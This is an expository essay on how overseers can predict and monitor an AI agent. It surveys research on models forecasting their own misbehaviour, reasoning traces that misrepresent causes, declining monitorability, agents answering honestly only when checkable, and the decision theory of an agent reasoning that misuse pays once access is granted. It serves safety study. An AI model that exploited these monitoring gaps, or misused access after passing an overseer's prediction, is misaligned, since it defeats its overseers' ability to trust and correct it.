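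They also trained models to predict each other from the same kind of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time about itself, and Llama was correct 36.6% of the time about GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't make it as accurate as Llama at predicting that behaviour.

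The models failed to predict properties that depended on a long answer. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model works out the first few words of its answer internally and then uses them to determine the property, which would not be possible for a whole review. An invoice agent decides what to do with a password after pages of reasoning and several tool calls, so predicting its decision is more like predicting the sentiment of a review than the second character of a short answer.

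Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own behavior on a question closer to safety, whether it would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for results like these. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model can just because it is more similar to itself. A fairer comparison would use a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random initialization.

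They tested 21 open models this way. For pairs of sentences, they calculated which one a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. The more alike two models were, the better one model's replies matched the other's probabilities. After the researchers allowed for that similarity, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

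Song and colleagues' result weakens the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama, but it doesn't contradict the gains from training, because they didn't train their models to predict themselves. Another of Binder's experiments holds up better because it compared two versions of the same model. The researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although they hadn't trained it to predict the new behaviour.

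Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that even without special training, models can predict their own behavior better than other models can (p = 0.021). They did not control for similarity, so Song's objection applies here too. In one task especially relevant to an overseer, they had models reason in writing about ethical dilemmas, ten times each, and recorded how often the models chose each action. They then asked the models to predict those choices without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. This suggests that a model can partly predict the outcome of its reasoning, at least for a short dilemma with two options.

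### Predicting misconduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own misbehaviour, including lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking policies. Using nine evaluations and nine models, they measured how often each model misbehaved under different conditions. They then asked the models to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with its behaviour, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they didn't help identify which conditions were risky.

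| What the model was given | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Removing the model from the question therefore did not make the predictions worse. With the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did, and the other models' average measured behaviour predicted it better still (0.53). The newest models had become better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own.

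The average of other models is useless as a predictor where models differ a lot. In one of the two evaluations of whether agents break policies, its correlation was −0.09. Self-prediction reached only 0.11 there, even though the models saw how each task began. This may be partly because long interactions are hard to predict from their openings.

Blandfort and Pawar also ran the models on invented scenarios similar to the real tests. On average, the results had a correlation of 0.14 with the measured rates, lower than for asking with the exact questions. But on an evaluation of misaligned conduct by agents, running the models predicted better than asking, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.18. This is a single evaluation, but it is one of the closest to the password case.

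Some evidence points the other way. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted another's behaviour with the help of an explanation. Explanations from the model being predicted helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. Because the comparison was with other families, it doesn't settle Song's objection. The finance director also needs an estimate of how often the agent would misbehave, and producing one is a different task from explaining behaviour.

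### What the agent would have decided without a fact

Suppose the agent pays a doubtful invoice after reading an angry message from a manager, and the company asks whether it would have paid without the message. Researchers use the term "hypothetical consistency" for agreement between what a model says it would do in a hypothetical case and what it actually does in that case.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They gave the models each decision with and without the person's race and gender, and measured the difference between each model's scores for "yes" and "no". Including race and gender changed this difference by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A change of 1.34 is enough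 to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

The researchers then asked the models to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the person's race and gender. These answers were even further from what the models had decided without that information, by 5.46 for Qwen and 9.24 for GPT-4.1. The models' ordinary answers therefore matched those decisions better than their attempts to reconstruct them did.

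A model can find out what it would have decided without knowing race and gender by sending the question, with those details removed, to a fresh copy of itself. When Christian and Mazor supplied the copy's answer, GPT-4.1 and Qwen mostly adopted it. But the models seldom queried a copy on their own initiative. When asked what they would have decided, GPT-4.1 did so in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%.

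The company can do this without the agent's help by deleting the manager's message and running the agent on the same invoice many times. These runs show how likely the agent is to pay without the message, but not what it would have done in that one past run. This method doesn't work for the real password, because the copy would need a real password too.

### Not knowing and not saying

A model's prediction of its own behavior can be wrong because the model lacks the information or because it has the information and doesn't report it. Fixing the first problem requires giving the model a better way to get the information, and fixing the second requires giving it a reason to report what it has.

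Models seem to have more information about their own behaviour than their stated rates show. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, it answered 0% for every subject. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. Asking which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour, without asking for a rate, raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22.

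But concealment doesn't explain most of the failure. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. If the models had known their misbehaviour rates and hidden them, this technique might have revealed the rates. It revealed nothing where direct questions had failed.

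Christian and Mazor's work on disputes between a user and someone else offers a clearer case of a model having an answer but sometimes not giving it. They gave GPT-4.1 the unbiased verdict of a copy that didn't know which side the user was on. Even when instructed not to take the user's side, GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

Models also have some ability to report their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept could have affected their text, so they can't have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey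 calls the ability highly unreliable, and models never encounter this kind of injection in normal use.

Information can also be present in a model's activations without reaching its answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the activations. Early in the training of the open model OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The early model had presumably not yet learned to use the information, so a gap between a probe's result and a model's answer isn't proof of dishonesty.

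The invoice agent's overseer usually can't tell which kind of failure to expect, and a denial is weak evidence in either case. Suppose the finance director thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent would misuse a password. If 99% of agents that wouldn't misuse it deny that they would, and 95% of agents that would misuse it also deny it, a denial lowers that estimate only to 9.6%. An admission would raise it to 36%. So it is worth asking, mainly because an agent will occasionally admit that it would misuse the password.

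### What training for honest answers can show

Developers can train a model to predict its own behavior in cases they can run, by rewarding predictions that match what it does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to say whether a given edit to a prompt would change what they had just done. These models did much better than models without this training on new cases and on prompts from a different source. They also improved on a separate test, in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and ask the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

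Such training doesn't always generalize as well. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Binder's models showed no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but not of behaviour in general. The training also changed the behaviour, so the model partly described how it had behaved before the training. A company that trains its agent this way has to measure the agent's behaviour again afterwards.

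An agent can also predict its own actions accurately by relying on a cue that doesn't determine them. Suppose the agent mostly holds long invoices and has learned to predict "hold" whenever an invoice is long. It will usually be right, but it will be wrong about any long invoice that it would pay. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found this problem in models' reports of internal signals and reduced it by training on deliberate changes to those signals.

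Training on checkable questions may also fail to make an agent honest about what it would do when nobody can check. Suppose one agent always gives its best estimate of what it would do, and another does so only when someone could find out. The training rewards both equally, and both would pass any further test made of checkable questions. The company could reduce this problem by asking about cases that the agent thinks are uncheckable but that the company can check. For example, it could ask what the agent would do with a password that the agent has reason to think is real, then run a copy of the agent with a dummy password. This works only if neither the question nor the dummy reveals the test.

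Even an agent that always gives its best estimate can be wrong. It may predict that it would report the password, then use it when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries. Running the case is better than asking if the company can stage it; otherwise, the company has no direct way to check the agent's answer. The most practical use of self-prediction is choosing what to test. The company can ask the agent and other models which of 1,000 invoices are most likely to lead the agent to misuse the password, and run those first.

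### Whether activations improve predictions

Reading a model's activations avoids relying on its self-reports. But this is only worth the trouble if the activations predict what the model will do on new inputs better than its observed behaviour alone does.

Karvonen and colleagues used a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min", which didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. After the program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

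The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials Claude could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features, each with a short label. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations.

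None of the tools improved predictions over the conversation alone, for either target model, whether the predictor was GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Such a tool might show that the invoice agent had registered the password as valuable without showing whether the agent would use it.

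The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and investigators try to find it. The tools may therefore be more useful when a model's visible conduct doesn't reveal the behaviour. But the behaviours in these games come from narrow training, and nobody knows how well the results apply to behaviour that arises naturally.

Probes have a different limitation, because they need labelled examples. To train one to predict misuse, the company would need runs in which the agent misused a password, and it may have none. It could use runs with dummy passwords, but a probe may not carry over to new inputs. Rubin's probes were sensitive to changes in the text and the sentence numbering. The researchers could also find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained model, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the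 information. Activations had their clearest success, a narrower one, in Wu and Hilton's small models, where they gave better estimates of rare outputs than ordinary sampling did.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Their reasoning can show why an agent left a planted password alone, which its behavior can't. The company has some reason to expect the same restraint with a real password if the agent wrote that it had no authority to use the account, but not if it wrote that the file looked like a test.

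That inference depends on the written reasons being the ones that caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues ran their program on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, and some where the reasoning misrepresented the cause. Christian and Mazor point to research suggesting that written reasoning is more reliable when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. They add that the reasoning could become less informative as models improve and can solve more problems without it.

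The decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 may be an example. Whatever caused the decline, a reasoning trace with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of good conduct in this model than in earlier ones.

A company that upgrades its agent should therefore remeasure how often the agent's reasoning reveals misconduct. It can do this with staged runs, where it can see what the agent did. Suppose a monitor that reads only the reasoning catches 90% of misconduct by the old agent and 60% by the new one, with no false alarms. Nine alerts in a month would suggest about 10 cases of misconduct by the old agent, but about 15 by the new one.

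## Whether perfect prediction is possible

All of the methods so far give an overseer estimates, but the overseer can predict the agent exactly if it has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the exact input, the random numbers the sampler will use, and a computer that does the arithmetic in the same order. The overseer can then run a copy of the agent first, and the copy's output will match the agent's token for token. The invoice company could do this tonight for an invoice its agent will handle tomorrow, using isolated systems where no money moves.

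The company can't do this for an invoice it hasn't received, and it can't run every possible prompt in advance. There are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a computer that had run a billion of them a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27.

The company would also have to predict how the world responds to the agent. If the agent emails a supplier, its next prompt contains the supplier's answer, so a copy running ahead needs that answer before the supplier has written it. If processing an invoice takes ten model calls, and each of the nine tool results in between could have 1,000 forms, that one invoice could develop in 10^27 ways. A copy that stayed just one step ahead would let the company block a bad action before it happens, but so would holding the agent's own request until someone has looked at it.

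### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It might be possible to work out what a program would do on every input by examining the program, without running it on each one. Two theorems limit this approach, and people often cite them as proof that nobody can predict or control AI.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this in every case. To see why, suppose someone had written a program H that always gives the right answer. We could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H answers that it would stop, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever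 H answers about it, so H can't always be right.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives a proof for the property of harming people, and the same proof works for misusing passwords. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I without access to the bank and, if T stops, submits a payment with the password. This new program misuses the password exactly when T stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given program would misuse a password would therefore solve the halting problem.

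*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure that can answer the question for every program, but that it may still be possible to answer it for a particular program. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints "invoice held" and stops can see that it will never misuse a password.

### Why a trained model is an easier case

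Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and checking them all would answer any question about its outputs. Any such question is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure is guaranteed to answer it. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 16,610 bits, which allows about 10^5000 possible inputs, far too many to check.

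There may be faster methods than checking every input, but they have limits too. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether there is any input that would make an encoder give a certain result. Encoders are related to today's language models, but they only read text and don't write it. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, the problem is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the encoder stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. Even then, it is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

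Turning a model into an agent can bring the halting problem back. Melo and colleagues note that each call to the model ends, but a program that keeps calling it may run forever. Suppose an email asks the invoice agent to run an attached program and pay the sender when the program finishes. If the agent would comply, and could use unlimited time and memory, no general procedure could determine which of these emails would lead to a payment. If the company stops every attached program after an hour, anyone can find out whether an email would lead to a payment by running its program for up to an hour.

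Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build systems whose safety they can prove, instead of trying to prove things about arbitrary systems. One of their designs passes each output through a checking program, which replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. The invoice company could put a similar checker between the agent and the bank to reject any payment request that uses a login other than the agent's own. The company could then prove, without predicting the model's behavior, that no payment made with a stray password would get through by that route. The agent might still try to make one, so the proof doesn't establish a low propensity for misuse. The approach also depends on defining what is acceptable, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty. A rule that lets through only payments for genuine invoices would be harder to write than the rule about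 logins.

### Claims that nobody can predict or contain AI

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one way to harm people. Under these assumptions, they argue, containment would require deciding whether an arbitrary program does harm, which no procedure can do.

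These assumptions aren't enough to prove that a particular machine is unpredictable. For example, a machine could run any program it received, display the result and never use its harmful operation. Whether a machine will do harm is undecidable only if the answer depends on the results of arbitrary computations and the machine has unlimited memory and time. The definition of containment is also very strict, because it counts stopping a harmless run as a failure, while an overseer can accept some needless stops.

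Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has some property, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They think these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but the halting problem doesn't settle how much usefulness people would have to give up for safety.

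In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that questions about one fixed, finite system are decidable, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But the paper argues that this doesn't help with an AI that modifies itself, because no algorithm can determine, for every system and every way of modifying it, whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

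This is a serious problem for an AI that rewrites itself without anyone's approval, but the invoice company chooses which versions of its agent to install and can examine each one as a new fixed system. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast. An overseer can give up completeness by using a checker that approves a system only when it finds a proof of safety. Such a checker would never approve an unsafe system, though it would reject many safe ones.

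*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof, without using the theory of computation, that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof fails if the person can use a computer, because someone who runs an exact copy of a system can predict its output without becoming any more intelligent. At most, the argument shows that people relying on their own thinking can't predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. They may still predict some, just as a chess amateur can often tell that a champion is about to recapture a queen.

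Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. This kind of prediction relies on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. It helps the finance director less, because they don't know whether avoiding unauthorised payments matters to the agent when a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries.

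### When there is no shortcut

Computational irreducibility is a different limit. The idea comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who argued that for some processes, no method of prediction is faster than going through every step. A clock, by contrast, can be predicted with a simple formula. To find where its hour hand will be in a million hours, we divide a million by 12 and take the remainder, which is 4, so the hand will be four hours further on.

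A process can be irreducible and still decidable, because we can run it and see what happens. Running a program doesn't solve the halting problem, though, since a program that hasn't stopped yet might stop later. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an abstract computer with only six working states that stops after more than 10^36,534 steps, so someone could watch it for a lifetime and wrongly conclude that it would run forever.

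People sometimes confuse the two ideas. Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian as saying that Turing and Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties "without actually running said algorithm". But running an algorithm may not show whether it has a given property either, and programmers can prove many things about particular programs without running them. For example, if the sampler never selects a certain token, we know the agent will never write it.

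Even if a language model is irreducible, an overseer may still be able to predict what matters. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a process can be irreducible in detail but predictable at a coarser level that ignores small differences. A propensity is a coarse description of this kind. The company may have no quicker way to learn the exact wording of tomorrow's emails than to run the agent, but it can still estimate how many of 100,000 invoices the agent will pay twice.

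### An agent that does the opposite

One kind of prediction is impossible even for an overseer with unlimited computing power and all the relevant information. The philosopher Michael Scriven described the problem in 1965, and *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives a simple version.

A predictor has to write down, at a set time, whether an agent will later choose 0 or 1. If P is the prediction and A is the action, the prediction is correct when

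P = A

Now suppose the agent sees the prediction before it acts, and always does the opposite:

A = not-P

For the prediction to be correct, we would need

P = not-P

which is impossible. If the predictor writes 0, the agent chooses 1, and if the predictor writes 1, the agent chooses 0.

An agent like this is called contrapredictive, and it doesn't need free will or even much intelligence. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes an imaginary box that has a red light and a green light and flashes whichever colour wasn't predicted. An engineer could try to make the invoice agent contrapredictive by telling it to pay any invoice it is predicted to hold and hold any it is predicted to pay.

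More information wouldn't help the predictor. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the agent will choose 1. But if the predictor writes 1, the agent will choose 0.

### Predicting from outside

Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by distinguishing an external predictor, which is outside the universe, from an embedded predictor, which is part of it. In a deterministic universe, its initial state U₀ settles both what the embedded predictor writes and what the agent does:

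P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

An external predictor makes its own prediction, P*, which is correct if P* = A. This adds one equation and one new unknown, so there is always a solution. In the example, the external predictor can predict both that the embedded predictor will write 0 and that the agent will choose 1. The embedded predictor is correct if P = A, which adds an equation but no new unknown, because the initial state already determines P. There are then three equations for two unknowns, and the equations may contradict one another.

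The paradox doesn't prevent an overseer from making accurate predictions that the agent never learns. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) notes that a predictor embedded in the universe it predicts can store the correct answer in its memory, as long as it doesn't reveal it. The company could show its contrapredictive agent a forecast of "hold" and write the correct forecast, "pay", in a file the agent can't read.

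But the agent may learn the prediction even if the file is hidden. In Scriven's original version, the agent has the same information as the predictor and works out the prediction for itself. An invoice agent with access to the company's forecasting software might be able to do this. Rummens also warns that a predictor can give its prediction away by acting on it. If the company removes a folder just before the agent was going to open it, the agent may guess what the company predicted.

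In most predictions, the predictor's influence on the outcome is too small to matter. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of calculating Jupiter's orbit, where we can ignore the gravitational effect of our own calculations. Predictions about human conduct, however, often influence the outcome. Ismael mentions election forecasts that affect who turns out to vote, and investors who respond to one another's predictions.

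### What causes the paradox

Scriven thought the paradox revealed something essentially unpredictable about human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused whether the agent's choice follows logically from the facts, which it does, with whether a predictor inside the universe can foresee it. Such a predictor has to make its prediction as a physical event, and that event can change the choice.

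Others have traced the paradox to the halting problem. The two arguments are similar, since the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable uses a program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted about it. But Rummens points out that in clear cases of the paradox nothing is undecidable, because everyone can calculate what the agent will do. Ismael also rejects the idea that computational limits explain why people can't predict their own decisions. Even if you could simulate your decision quickly and perfectly, you could still look at the result and do something else.

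Ismael's explanation has two parts. One is that determinism doesn't make a perfect predictor inside the universe possible. To deduce a future event from the laws of physics, a predictor would need to know the complete state of the universe at some time. Nothing inside the universe can know that its information is complete, because an influence it hasn't observed may still be on its way. The invoice company has an everyday version of this problem whenever an email it doesn't know about will reach the agent tomorrow.

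The other part is that revealing a prediction interferes with what it predicts. This explanation is more useful to an overseer, because the predictor knows exactly how the box with two lights works and still can't give it a correct prediction.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst criticises a related explanation, that a predictor can't measure the world precisely enough, because a contrapredictive device can be built to tolerate small errors, so that even an imperfect predictor could work out what it will do. Dorst argues that the laws of nature are just patterns in everything that ever happens, including what the device will do. On this view, a predictor that will meet such a device can't already know all the laws. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox implies anything about whether deterministic systems are predictable.

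The disagreement matters little to an overseer, because on every account a plain yes-or-no forecast will be wrong if a working contrapredictive agent sees it and has time to react. Such an agent does the opposite of what it is predicted to do.

### Announcing a probability

The overseer can sometimes avoid the paradox by announcing a probability instead. Let p be the announced probability that the agent will do A, and let f(p) be the actual probability after it hears p. The announcement is correct if

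f(p) = p

A value of p that satisfies this is called a fixed point. The table gives f(p) for three possible agents:

| Announced probability of A | Agent does A with probability 1 − p | Agent does A only if p is below 0.5 | Agent does A only if p is 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an agent is told a forecast that it will do A with probability p. If it then does A with probability 1 − p, it tends to go against the forecast, but a forecast of 0.5 is still correct. If it instead does A exactly when p is below 0.5, no forecast is correct, because any forecast below 0.5 makes A certain and any other forecast makes A impossible.

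The two agents differ because the probability changes smoothly for one and jumps for the other. If f is continuous, it always has at least one fixed point, where f(p) = p. This is because f(p) can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1, so an unbroken curve must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere. If f jumps, it can skip over that line and have no fixed point.

The company could look for a fixed point by running copies of the agent many times with each announcement from 0% to 100% and comparing the announced rates with the measured ones. There may be no match, since "49%" and "50%" are different text to a language model and could lead to very different behaviour. A match may also be of little use. If the only correct announcement about a password is that the agent has a 50% chance of misusing it, the company should remove the password.

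### Choosing which prediction comes true

Suppose an agent does A if and only if the overseer announces a probability p of at least 0.5 that it will. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 are then both correct, because the agent won't do A in the first case and will in the second. The overseer can therefore decide what the agent does by choosing which of the two to announce.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that no predictor can be accurate and also share its predictions with an agent that always does the opposite of what it hears. But if the agent sometimes acts as predicted, the predictor can control it by choosing among the predictions that would come true. The paper adds that the agent also has some power, because how it responds to predictions determines which ones would come true.

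Ismael describes an extreme case in which someone asks a predictor what answer it is about to display. Any answer will be correct, so the predictor can choose whichever one has the effects it prefers. This is also a simple way for a system to predict itself. Takács argues that a physical agent can't predict its own future states, even if it is deterministic. That can't be true of every action, because a program can output a message saying it will print 7 and then print 7.

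Suppose the invoice agent meets 20 passwords a year, each misuse costs $50,000, and the agent always acts as forecast. The company loses nothing if it announces that the agent will never misuse a password, and $1 million a year if it announces that the agent always will. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The company also can't tell from that accuracy what the agent would have done without a forecast, so it has to run copies of the agent that never see one.

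## Agents that know they are predicted

A prediction can affect what an agent does even if the agent never sees it. The agent may know only that someone is predicting its behavior and that something it wants depends on the result. The invoice agent would be in this position if it knew that the finance director would give it access to the main payment account only after predicting that it would keep to approved payments. Philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge gives the agent a reason to behave well, and they mostly argue about it through an imaginary game with two boxes.

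### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first discussed the game in print in 1969, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives a careful version. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined the player and put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. The player knows all this and believes that the predictor is usually right, but can't see what it predicted.

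| | Prediction: opaque box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick described two ways of reasoning about the choice that both seem valid, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts. One is now associated with evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent does it. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. Then

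value of one box = R × 1,000,000

value of two boxes = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Taking one box is better when 2,000,000 × R is more than 1,001,000, so R has to exceed 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. At an accuracy of 90%, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000.

Causal decision theory rates an act only by its effects. The player's choice can't affect the contents of the opaque box, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. So a player who follows the theory takes both, however accurate the predictor is.

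Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy was 0.6. Neal thinks many people would still take only one. He favours taking both in every version of the problem that someone could build with present technology.

Those versions rely on statistics. A predictor could sort people into groups, such as philosophy graduate students, and predict that each person will do what most of their group does. Neal discusses a story in which a contestant knows that the predictor asked only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so she learns nothing more about it from her own choice. For evidential reasoning, R has to be the accuracy the player should expect given everything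 they know, which may differ from the predictor's average accuracy.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) shows that whether to take one box or two depends on how much more the predictor knows than the player. In the paper's version of the problem, the predictor calculates the probability that the player will take one box, then uses that probability as the chance of filling the opaque box. If the predictor has no more information than the player, this probability is the same whatever the player ends up doing, and even evidential reasoning favours taking both boxes.

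Suppose instead that the player's own estimate is 50%, and that the predictor's extra data will lead it to a figure of 60% or 40%, each equally likely. If the player takes one box, the predictor's figure was probably 60%, and the chance that the box is full is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If the player takes both, the chance is 48%. The difference of 4 percentage points is worth $40,000, far more than the $1,000 in the other box.

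In other theories, the agent chooses a policy instead of a single act. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned which situation it was in. Functional decision theory, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor may also have run or worked out, so one choice settles both the prediction and the act. Both theories recommend taking only one box if the predictor is accurate enough.

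All these theories have the agent compare what would happen under different choices, which is hard for an agent that knows itself well. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent is certain it won't do something, it gives that act a probability of zero, so calculating what would follow from the act means dividing zero by zero.

They also describe a program that can take $5 or $10. It tries to prove what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10. If it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the first because the program gets $5 and the second because logic counts any "if" claim as true when the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem implies that whenever we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true,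 we can prove the statement. So, given enough time, the program proves this statement and takes the $5.

### The overseer as predictor

Suppose the overseer gives the agent access to an account only if it predicts that the agent would comply with the rules. The access is worth V to the agent, because it helps with whatever the agent is trying to do, and misusing the access would add g. Without access the agent gets nothing. If the overseer is right with probability R about agents that would comply and about agents that would misuse the access, then

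value of complying = R × V

value of misusing = (1 − R) × (V + g)

Complying is better when

R > (V + g) / (2V + g)

If V is 100 and g is 20, the overseer has to be right more than 54.5% of the time, and if g rises to 10,000, more than 99.0% of the time. Capping payments to lower g can therefore increase compliance more than making predictions much more accurate.

These thresholds don't apply to every agent that reasons evidentially. In Newcomb's problem, the player chooses without seeing into the opaque box, but the invoice agent can misuse the account only once it has access, and by then it can infer that the overseer predicted compliance. It then compares V with V + g, so misuse looks better on evidential grounds too. Neal notes that supporters of both theories widely agree that taking both boxes is rational when both are transparent.

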